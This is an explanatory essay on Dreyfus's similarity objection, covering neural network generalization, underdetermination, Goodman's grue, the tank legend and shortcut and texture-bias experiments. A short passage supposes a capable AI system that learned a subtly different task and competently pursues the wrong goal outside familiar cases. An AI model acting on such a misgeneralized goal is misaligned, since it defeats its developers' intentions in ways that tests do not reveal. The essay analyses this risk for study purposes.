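# Dreyfus's similarity objection and the worry that AI systems generalize human concepts and values wrongly

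## How networks generalize, and why similarity matters

In his similarity objection, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a neural network, the kind of system behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), generalizes from examples by its own standard of similarity. He thought this standard would match the human one only if the network shared much of our brain, body and way of life, so he doubted that networks could acquire human skills. In the AI safety version of the objection, researchers now worry that a network that is clearly skilled may generalize a trained goal or value in unintended ways and act on it competently.

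Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early critic of AI (The Brains Blog, *In Memoriam*, 2017). He first criticized programs that worked by explicit rules, denying in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that such rules could capture all of human intelligence. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), he found neural networks more promising because they don't rely on such rules, but he doubted that they could generalize as people do.

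Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values people intend, including in situations nobody tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its topics both defining a system's purpose and assessing whether the system works as specified. Developers convey much of a learning system's purpose through examples, so whether the system does what they intend depends a good deal on how it extends those examples to new cases.

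### Training on examples

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The first units take in numbers. Each later unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, and passes on a result based on the sum. The last units produce the answer.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of learning to predict whether a mango at the Groningen market is good from its color (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). The smallest possible network for this task has one weight for color and one for softness, and here both start at 0.5. For a mango with color 0.5 and softness 0.8, the network outputs 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The buyer has eaten this mango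 and it was good, so the correct output is 1 and the network's output is 0.35 too low.

A standard training rule now changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight carried. With a step size of 0.5, the color weight rises by 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.09, and the softness weight by 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.8, or 0.14. The same mango now yields about 0.81, closer to 1. Training repeats this over many mangoes, good and bad, until the errors are small, and nobody has to write down what makes a mango good. Large networks are trained on the same principle, but they have more layers of units between input and output, and billions of weights, so the training program works backward from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error.

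The point of the exercise is the next mango. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), a paper that Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, define generalization this way: after enough examples of inputs that go with one output, the network should give that same output for further inputs of the same type. Statisticians have a more exact version, which avoids the word "type":

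- training error = the share of the training examples that the network gets wrong
- true risk = the probability that it gets a fresh case wrong
- generalization gap = the difference between the two

A network generalizes well, in this sense, when its training error is a good guide to its true risk. This definition assumes that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption. Much of machine learning's success has come under that condition. Cases that differ in kind from the training examples are out-of-distribution, and training error is no longer guaranteed to be a good guide to how the network will perform on them.

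Suppose the browner mangoes in the buyer's sample were also the softer ones, and these were the good ones. A network that relies on color alone and a network that relies on softness alone could both score perfectly, and would continue to do so as long as the market sold the same fruit. Then a stall brings in a variety that stays green when ripe. The color network rejects every ripe mango of this variety, and the softness network accepts them. Their identical test scores on the old fruit did not show that they would differ on the new one.

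A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones, even when the new ones are of the same kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard set of images with random ones. Common networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. When trained with the true labels, the same networks fitted their examples and also did well on new images. These networks can therefore memorize nearly anything, so the fit alone does not explain why they generalize. Something in the training procedure, together with the data, must favor some of the perfectly fitting solutions over others.

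### Representations and two kinds of similarity

What happens between input and output also matters. Each input produces a pattern of activity in the units in the middle of the network, which we can write as a list of numbers. This pattern is the network's representation of the input. If there are only two middle units, each representation is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. Here is how two imaginary networks, both trained to answer whether an animal can fly, might represent three animals.

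| Animal | Network A | Network B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | yes |
| Robin | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) | yes |
| Salmon | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | no |

In network A, the canary and the robin are close together, about 0.14 apart, and the salmon is far from both. The output unit only has to check whether the first of each animal's two numbers exceeds 0.5. In network B, the robin is closer to the salmon (0.8) than to the canary (1.13). Network B's output unit adds each animal's two numbers and checks whether the sum exceeds 0.5, which also gives the right answer.

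"The network treats canaries and robins as similar" can therefore mean that the network gives the two birds the same output, which is true of both networks, or that it represents them close together, which is true only of A. Representing them close together doesn't guarantee the same output. If network A's points stay where they are but its cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.85, its output separates the canary from the robin and could serve as an answer to "is it yellow?"

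Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this is no quirk of small examples. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no other machinery, where the representation of an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x (W₁ and W₂ being the tables of weights in the first and second layer). Take any invertible transformation Q, such as a rotation or a stretch, apply it after the first layer and undo it before the second:

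(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output stays exactly the same, but the representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x. Representations can vary so freely in this way that Braun and colleagues could arrange the items of a simple learning task in the shape of an elephant without losing any accuracy.

The freedom has limits. When the weights are as small as the task allows, only one pattern of similarities among the items is possible, and it reflects the task. Networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights also need representations that fit the task, but robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new cases don't require this. These are theorems about very simple networks, though the team's simulations of more realistic ones gave similar results. In the most general class of perfect solutions, training does not constrain at all how the network responds to a feature that was absent from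 every example.

The same division applies to similarity between two whole networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, separates functional measures, which compare the networks' outputs, from representational measures, which compare their internal activity. Networks A and B agree completely in their outputs but poorly in their internal activity.

The arrangement of the points made no difference to the answers for the three training animals, but it determines the answer for a new animal, because the network computes that answer from the new animal's representation. Suppose network A is given an ostrich. Its feathers and beak place it at (0.8, 0.25), between the canary and the robin, so the network wrongly answers that ostriches can fly.

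### What the examples leave open

A number series shows the same thing without a network. The series 2, 4, 8 can continue correctly with either 16 or 14. Most people choose 16, since each number is twice the one before. But 14 is correct if the numbers count the most regions that circles can divide a sheet of paper into. One circle makes two regions, inside and outside. Two circles make at most four, three make at most eight, and four make at most 14. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the formula for n circles, n² − n + 2, and the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the series as *A014206*: 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32, 44, 58.

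Nor are there just two candidates. The formula

2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 2, 4 and 8 for the first three terms whatever number one puts for c, because the added part is zero there. The fourth term is 16 + 6c, which can be anything at all. A fourth example would help, but it would not finish the job. With c = −1/3 the formula gives 14, as the circles do, and then 24 where the circles give 22.

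So whoever continues the series brings something to it that the three numbers do not contain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus mention such puzzles in intelligence tests, which work, they write, because "most human beings share a sense of what is simple and reasonable." Language models also bring something. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI's models of the time series with several valid continuations, such as 7, 11, 15, and a list of the possible rules. In one prompt they asked for the next number, and in a separate one for the rule. Had the models chosen at random among the valid answers, the two replies would have matched in roughly 9 to 15 percent of cases. They matched in 67 to 82 percent, and more often in the more capable models. The choice among rules was quite stable, then, though nothing in the numbers fixed it.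 (Stable does not mean human: the experiment compared each model with itself.)

A shared preference for simple rules could explain why networks and people generalize alike, but only if they measure simplicity in much the same way, and whether they do is part of what is in dispute. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a well-documented tendency of networks to favor simple functions. They argue that a network moves to a more complex function as its data grow, once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a rule's length depends on the language it is written in, so a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. In ordinary arithmetic, doubling is a short rule for continuing the sequence 2, 4, 8, and it gives 16. In a notation that had a single sign for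 "regions made by n circles" and had to spell out multiplication, 14 would be the obvious answer.

### Failing, or succeeding at something else

Imagine a teacher who writes 2, 4, 8 on the board and wants 16. One pupil writes 14, and, when the teacher asks for more, 22, 32 and 44. Another writes 14, 3 and 90. Both get the question wrong, but the first pupil is counting regions without a slip, and anyone who sees this can predict that 58 comes next. The second seems to be guessing. (Some formula fits 14, 3, 90 too, since some formula fits anything. What the second pupil lacks is a rule that lets an observer forecast the next answer.)

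Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw that the same doubt arises for networks. When a trained network gives an unexpected answer, its designer will call that a failure to generalize. But one could equally well say, they argue, that the network was "acting on a different definition of the type in question" all along, and that the unexpected answer only revealed the difference. For example, the network that classified mangoes by color was still applying that rule correctly when it was given green ones.

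A mango sorter that has learned a task slightly different from the intended one will missort some fruit. The same error matters more in a system that makes plans and carries them out. A system that has failed to learn its task tends to perform badly, and its users notice. But if it has learned a similar task instead, it behaves correctly in every familiar case, then competently pursues the wrong goal when the cases change.

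This shows only that the examples allow networks to settle on unintended rules, not that networks often do. Today's networks are also much larger than those of 1988, and they learn from huge amounts of human writing and images. Researchers report that separately trained networks come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, which in some respects resemble the way people represent them. If networks increasingly share concepts with one another and with us, does that weaken the safety worry?

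## Dreyfus's similarity objection, claim by claim

Dreyfus's objection contains four claims, some of which can be true while others are false, so whether such findings weaken the safety worry depends on which claim they bear on. Dreyfus did not separate the claims in the few pages that he and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering, first published in 1988 and that he reused, often word for word, for more than a decade. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the brothers added the problem of networks that disagree with one another. The fullest version is in Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Most of the argument about the body comes from his 1996 essay *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* and a later paper, *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*.

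| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | Any set of examples fits many different rules for new cases | No experiment could, since it is a point of logic |
| Network-disagreement | Networks that agree on their training cases may differ completely on new ones | Separately trained networks that keep giving the same answers to new cases |
| Human-difference | Networks will not see the similarities people see unless they share our brain structure, body, needs and upbringing | A network without these that extends examples as people do, even in unusual cases |
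| Incompetence | A network with different similarities cannot learn our skills or find its way about in our world | A network that has our skills although its similarities differ from ours |

### "What counts as the same type?"

As Dreyfus and Dreyfus defined generalization in 1988, it depends on which inputs count as the same type. The series 2, 4, 8 showed that the examples cannot settle this. Grouping a new case with the examples it most resembles doesn't settle it either, because, as Dreyfus pointed out in 1996, any two things are alike in countless respects and unlike in countless others, though people hardly notice this.

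He took the point from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) attacked a common account of how past experience shapes what we see. On that account, the front of an unfamiliar red house reminds a passer-by of houses with similar fronts, so the passer-by expects it to have a back like theirs. Merleau-Ponty objected that experiences can be similar in many ways. The red house also resembles a fire engine and a tomato, so resemblance alone doesn't explain why it reminds the passer-by of other houses. The passer-by must see it as a house before the right memories become relevant.

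The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with arithmetic in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Suppose the world contains only a canary, a robin and a salmon, and that belonging to any group of them counts as a property. The canary and the robin then share two properties: belonging to the pair canary-and-robin, and belonging to the whole trio. But each of the other two pairs also shares two properties. In a world of n things, any two of them share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The two birds seem more alike only because we give some properties, such as having feathers, more weight than others, such as being either a canary or a salmon.

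Goodman's better-known example is the invented word "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support the prediction that an emerald first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. "Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", much as doubling needs a long description in a notation without multiplication. Goodman's solution was that "green" has the better record, because people have long used it in successful predictions and hardly anyone has used "grue".

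W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that some standard of similarity must exist before any learning starts. A child rewarded for saying "yellow" in front of something yellow can learn the word only if the next yellow thing already seems to the child more like the first than a blue thing would. Quine thought this standard was innate. He explained its rough fit with the world by natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity misled them about food and danger tended to die before reproducing. People then revise the standard as they learn more. For example, a marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo.

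Dreyfus describes a network that receives chess positions and puts out moves, without being given a definition of similar positions. If it answers a new position with the move it learned for an old one, it has treated the two as similar, and there is no further fact about what they are similar in. Dreyfus counted this as an advantage because it avoids the difficulty Merleau-Ponty had raised for theories of stored memories. But it also creates the problem, because if "similar" just means whatever the trained network responds to in the same way, nothing guarantees that its standard of similarity matches ours.

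In the 1980s, engineers answered this objection by deciding beforehand which generalizations would be acceptable and building the network so that it could learn only those. They called this set the hypothesis space. With enough examples, only one generalization in the set would still fit. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that such a network displays its designer's intelligence, and that it will do well in the context the designer had in mind but lacks the common sense to adapt to another. So designers either restrict the network and supply the judgment themselves, or leave it unrestricted and cannot predict what it will learn.

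A network can represent almost any rule and still favor some over others, as the experiment with random image labels showed. The dilemma leaves out this possibility, which later turned out to matter. The omission doesn't affect the underdetermination claim. The remaining claims concern which rules networks favor.

### Networks against one another

The brothers' network-disagreement claim starts from the fact that two experienced doctors tend to agree about the next patient, even though they have seen different patients, in a different order, with different successes and failures. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that networks of the time gave no reason to expect such agreement. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of correct answers do not fix them all. The remaining weights depend on details such as the random weights before training, the way the designer encodes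 inputs and outputs, and the rule for changing the weights. Networks that differ in these details can agree on every training case and differ completely elsewhere. "If no two nets generalize similarly," the brothers conclude, "there is little reason to trust any particular one's responses to new cases."

Disagreement between two networks should worry a user because it guarantees errors, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two networks differ on 30 of 100 new cases, each of which has one right answer. At least one network is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so together they make at least 30 errors, and the worse one makes at least 15. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the networks are right, because they can agree on all 100 cases and be wrong about every one.

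The brothers also complained that researchers trained many networks with different designs and settings, tested them all on additional cases, and published the one that happened to do best. A good score selected this way is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

They had rather little evidence that networks really disagree, and the most detailed case is ambiguous. Dreyfus's book discusses NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to read English text aloud. Its trainers gave it several pages of text and the correct pronunciation of the middle letter in every string of seven characters. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training a native speaker could easily understand it. Researchers then retrained it from different random weights and looked for features that its middle units detected in every run, but found none.

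This result concerns representations, however, which can differ between networks that give the same answers, so it shows nothing directly about disagreement on new text. And a note to the book's introduction complicates even the internal finding. The relations among the patterns of activity did have a consistent structure, whatever the starting weights. Dreyfus set this aside because the structure reflected the correct pronunciations as well as the letters, and he was asking whether the network had discovered a theory of its input. For the question whether separately trained networks end up alike, it is an early piece of evidence that in some respects they do. (The same note withdraws an argument of 1988, that a network's features cannot be real features of its subject because each correction changes them. Dreyfus came to think this begged the question, since a network that had found the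 right features would need no more correcting.)

The claim is only that trained networks *can* differ completely, and that *if* none generalize alike, we should trust none. Whether it holds depends on how often networks differ, which researchers have since measured on a large scale.

### The tank story

Both 1992 works illustrate the objection with a now-famous story. The army wanted a network that could spot tanks among trees. Researchers photographed a forest without tanks, then with tanks partly hidden in it, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It succeeded, even on photographs from both sets that they had held back from training, but it failed completely on new photographs they took later. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and those without were from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

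The story is a legend. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call it one in their article, but Dreyfus tells it as fact in his book. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story's history and collects dozens of versions. In some, the tanks appear on the cloudy day. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in one, the two films differed in brightness after they were developed. The chain of citations usually ends with Dreyfus, and nobody has found a report of the experiment.

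The tank story probably began with a suggestion by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had checked. The speaker may have been presenting the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, which would have kept any rebuttal out of print. Their group's preliminary studies even used a processing step that removes overall brightness. According to *The Neural Net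 Tank Urban Legend*, people dropped the uncertainty from Fredkin's suggestion as they retold it.

As a thought experiment, the story still illustrates underdetermination well. "Tank" and "sunshine" go together in every photograph from the first two days, so the labels don't determine which one the network should detect. Dreyfus says that detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks. He also claims more broadly that a network must share our commonsense understanding if it is to share our sense of appropriate generalization. The story supports this claim much less well. The researchers knew they were looking for tanks, but nothing in the network's training data specified that. A person given two unlabeled piles of forest pictures, one bright and one gloomy, might well sort them by the weather too. To show that networks differ from people, one would have to give both the same information,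 which real experiments on unintended cues have done better than the legend.

### Three ways the body narrows the choice

If examples allow so many generalizations, it is puzzling that people agree as much as they do. Dreyfus answered in 1996 that the human body limits the possible generalizations in three ways.

The brain's built-in structure comes first. Certain constancies are part of perception from the start, as if we had already learned them. For example, a plate seen from the side casts an oval image on the eye, but we see a round plate and group it with other round things. A learner without such constancies might group it with oval things, such as eggs.

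The body also affects the order and frequency of experience. A child handles things within reach early and often, and seldom handles things that are too big, too small or too far away. By contrast, when a network learns from a trainer's examples, the trainer decides which examples it sees and in what order. The later paper adds that the various ways of reaching and gripping nearby things are an obvious source of shared similarities. For example, people with hands group a cup with a mug because they grip both in similar ways.

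The third constraint is what counts as success. Learning strengthens whatever leads to success, so two learners with the same experiences but different measures of success will come to group things differently. Engineers define success for their networks, but Dreyfus thought people judge it by a bodily sense of coping well. He took this from Merleau-Ponty's idea that people and higher animals always tend toward a "maximum grip" on their situation. For example, a visitor in a gallery steps back from a large painting and closer to a small one until the view is right, usually without thinking about it. In the later paper, Dreyfus makes this bodily sense a separate source of similarity. He argues that actions count as alike if they reduce the same felt imbalance, and that a network without a body feels no such imbalance.

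Upbringing also matters. We see a chair as something to sit on because our bodies get tired and can bend to fit it, we have learned to sit, and we grew up among people who sit on chairs. Dreyfus remarks that in traditional Japan no one would feel drawn to sit on a chair.

The human-difference claim became stronger between 1988 and 1996. In 1988 the brothers wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. They already held, though, that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, a network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a body that can be hurt. Their 1992 article drops the "perhaps" and adds socialization to the list. By 1996 Dreyfus considered the odds against a bodiless network generalizing as we do "overwhelming", and concluded that networks would not acquire our skills until engineers put them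 into robots with bodies like ours.

Dreyfus's argument does not show that a network without a body must generalize differently from people. He says that the three constraints may be enough to explain why people generalize alike, but his conclusion requires them to be necessary, so that nothing else could lead a learner to the same similarities. His own description suggests other ways to reach them. Every network has some built-in structure, some order of experience and some measure of success, and when a trainer supplies the examples and defines success, human judgment shapes the network even though it has no human body. It is still reasonable to presume that learners built so differently will generalize differently somewhere, most likely where the similarities people see depend on having hands, getting tired or feeling pain.

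### Shared instruction

Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed a way to make networks generalize alike. They argue that experts agree partly because they began with the same lessons. Beginners at chess learn explicit rules about the value of pieces and control of the center, and medical students learn the same textbook categories. This instruction leaves their brains similar in important respects. Later experience changes each brain differently, and nobody can then describe the expert's knowledge as a set of rules. But the changes are rarely large enough to produce totally different responses to the same situation. If networks could begin with a similar grounding instead of random weights, the arbitrariness of their generalizations "might be avoided".

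Today's language models do begin with something of the kind. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it on the narrower tasks and manners they want. By then the model has formed categories from text in which people sort, compare, praise and complain about almost everything. Different developers also use much of the same writing. On Goodman's view of "grue", pretraining should help a good deal, because the text contains a long record of people using "green" and not "grue".

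Image networks show the effect on a small scale. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* says that an engineer with only a few hundred tank photographs would now normally start from a network already trained on a million or so varied images. Such a network already responds strongly to edges and shapes, and further training would not easily make it drop all of these tendencies and rely on overall brightness. The essay presents this as an expectation, not an experimental result, but it describes just the remedy the Dreyfus brothers had in mind.

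The parallel is incomplete in two ways. First, human pupils receive explicit concepts from a teacher whose body and childhood were similar to theirs, so they usually understand the lesson as the teacher means it. A language model has to extract its concepts from examples of text, which, like any examples, fit more than one rule. Pretraining moves this underdetermination to an earlier stage, where there is vastly more data to reduce it. Second, Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that concepts such as "weakness on the king side" emerge only from having real experience in many contexts, which is different from reading about it.

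Common instruction is therefore a stronger reply to the claim that networks disagree with one another than to the claim that they differ from humans. Networks that all learn from the same library may come to agree, including on mistakes that no human reader of the library would make.

### Finding one's way about

The incompetence claim, which follows directly in the texts, is that a network that does not respond to our similarities cannot learn our skills and so "will fail to find its way about in our world". In Dreyfus's example, a system treats mirror images of the same object as different, but groups together whatever casts the same shadow or has any red on it. He says we would call such a system unteachable rather than admire its originality. In the 1996 essay, he writes that bodiless networks look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

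Dreyfus allowed exceptions. According to the 1992 article, there is no theoretical reason why networks could not play chess well, since biological needs and social behavior hardly matter there, and networks might also become expert in other isolated domains. In 1996 Dreyfus granted that even a being without a body could master chess on an imagined board. Victories at board games therefore do not refute him, and a fair test needs skills that depend on common sense.

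In his 1992 book, Dreyfus used children's stories as a test of AI. He wrote that early programs failed on them because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Current language models have no bodies and no childhood, yet they easily answer questions about such stories, including what the characters want and why they are upset.

Long working tasks also test the ability to tell what is relevant, which Dreyfus thought essential. He imagines a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. The substitute batter has a lower average than the man he replaces, but a higher one in day games and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. More facts will not help, because the manager's skill lies in seeing which of them matter now. A programmer who works for days on unfamiliar software faces this problem constantly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they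 take human testers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original comparison, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds far longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

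A defender of Dreyfus can answer that software is an isolated domain after all, because a computer can check whether a program works. METR's results on work that is harder to check partly support this reply. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy in coding and mathematics and hard where nobody can define success exactly.

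Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that learning from rewards needs a rule for when to give the reward, and that games supply such a rule but ordinary human life does not. People sense directly from their needs and emotions whether they are doing well. He deserves credit for describing where models still lag. But this is a difficulty in training, and developers may find ways around it other than building a body. A model can also judge arguments less well than people do and still be far from hopelessly stupid.

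Another defense is that tests of this kind miss what Dreyfus cared about most. His examples of skill include returning a tennis serve, hammering in a nail and easing off the accelerator on a highway off-ramp, where an expert responds to the situation without deliberating. Writing excellent software is not evidence that a model has these skills. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) cites Dreyfus and extends this argument to conversation. She argues that people work out together how to understand one another as they go along, in the unpredictable circumstances of a shared world, and that digital input cannot capture this ability. She says she does not mean to belittle what computers can do.

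If the missing ability affects performance, for example how well a speaker notices and repairs a misunderstanding, researchers can test for it, and models may or may not catch up. If it never affects performance, Suchman may be right about what human conversation is, but she is no longer defending the incompetence claim, which was a prediction of failure. Software tests leave that claim open for bodily skills. As a general claim about networks without human bodies, it is false, because they have learned many of our skills, including the understanding of everyday situations that Dreyfus thought would be hardest for them.

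### Skill without shared similarities

This success has two possible explanations. If the incompetence claim is true, a network can learn our skills only if it shares our similarities. Current models would then have to share them, perhaps because they have read so much of our writing, and the human-difference claim would be false. The other possibility is that the incompetence claim is false, and a network can learn our skills while sorting the world differently.

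Chess shows that the conditional does not hold in general. A network needs good moves to win, but it might group positions in a way that no grandmaster would recognize. As long as the positions in each group share a good move, the grouping will never make it lose a game. Everyday skills are harder than chess to separate from human similarities, but the reasoning still applies in part. A network can perform well on a set of tasks by giving acceptable answers on them, even if it reaches those answers differently than we do or would diverge from us when the cases change.

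Suppose two networks are tested on the same 100 cases, each case has one right answer, and each network makes at most 5 errors. Whenever their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most 10 cases. If the right answers are the ones people give, each network differs from people on at most 5. Competence therefore limits disagreement, both among networks and between networks and people, on cases of the kind tested. The calculation gives no limit for out-of-distribution cases, so the network-disagreement and human-difference claims can both be true there, even of networks that pass every test. The underdetermination claim holds whatever the networks can do.

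Dreyfus did not regard unfamiliar similarities as dangerous, and given his incompetence claim, he had no reason to. If that claim is right, a network that grouped things in an alien way would fail at ordinary tasks, people would call it stupid, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Without the claim, people could come to rely on the network before any failure revealed that it groups things differently from them.

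## Shortcut learning and underspecification

Researchers have found many networks that rely on cues nobody intended, and the evidence for these cases is much better than for the tank legend. One network learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example by a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such unintended cues shortcuts. They predict the right answer in training but fail when conditions change.

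### What makes a cue a shortcut

Their simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

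| Rule for telling stars from moons | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures with new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize each training picture (overfitting) | works | fails | fails |
| Go by position (shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape (intended) | works | works | works |

An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does badly on an ordinary test with new examples. A network that has learned a shortcut can still do well on that test, because the cue it relies on is in the test pictures too.

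A shortcut differs from both bias in the data and a plain error. Most photographs of cows show them on grass. This bias makes a shortcut possible, but a network has learned the shortcut only if it relies on the grass. A plain error follows no rule, so if a smudge on the lens makes a network miss one cow, we learn little about how it will do on the next. A network that relies on grass will keep missing cows on beaches, and it may report grazing sheep on an empty green hillside.

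Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut as generalization in an unintended direction, which is close to what the Dreyfus brothers had said about networks with a different definition of the type. Whether something counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what people intend, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in color, which rats see poorly. This fits Dreyfus's view of the body rather well, since smell is an obvious cue for a rat but the human experimenters did not think of it. A network's design similarly affects which shortcuts it takes. The network that learned positions had a design that made positions easy to use, and another common design, the convolutional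 network, would have prevented this shortcut.

### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment on unintended cues tested whether networks recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They used a program that applies the style of one picture to another, and made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

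The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 percent, and the four networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. ResNet-50, a widely used network that classified the cat as an Indian elephant, scored 22.1 percent.

ResNet-50 can also learn to favor shape over texture. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same kind of network on the repainted images. The share of shape choices rose to 81 percent. Another test showed that a network can label many ordinary photographs without using overall shape, which is why these photographs do so little to teach it. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal, had the right label among its first five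 guesses for 70 percent of ordinary photographs. When the team trained and tested such a network on the repainted images, the figure was 10 percent.

Later networks came closer to people, though unevenly. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, in which some newer ones relied more on shape but still much less than people do. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their very large network had the most humanlike balance of shape and texture up to then. Image generators soon overtook it. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), three of them, used as classifiers, chose the shape in 92, 93 and 99 percent of cases, the same range as individual people.

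Models that answer questions about images did not do as well. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that they chose shape about 53 to 74 percent of the time when picking from a list. Changing the wording of the request could move the share between 49 and 72 percent, so the preference depended partly on what the user asked for. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language during training also shifts image networks markedly from texture toward shape.

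All these percentages come from images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and there are now good reasons to distrust the original set. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out three flaws in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The "textures" also carried colors and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture than shape did. The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

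Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as parts of an object. A smoothing filter reduced texture. Twenty people took the same test, this time with words on the buttons. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

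| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape and much less on texture. Better training removed much of its difference from people, and CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with written descriptions, came very close to matching them. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 already classified confidently, so the results may not hold for difficult pictures. The cues also varied depending on the subject, with networks trained on medical images relying more on color and those trained on satellite and aerial images relying more on texture.

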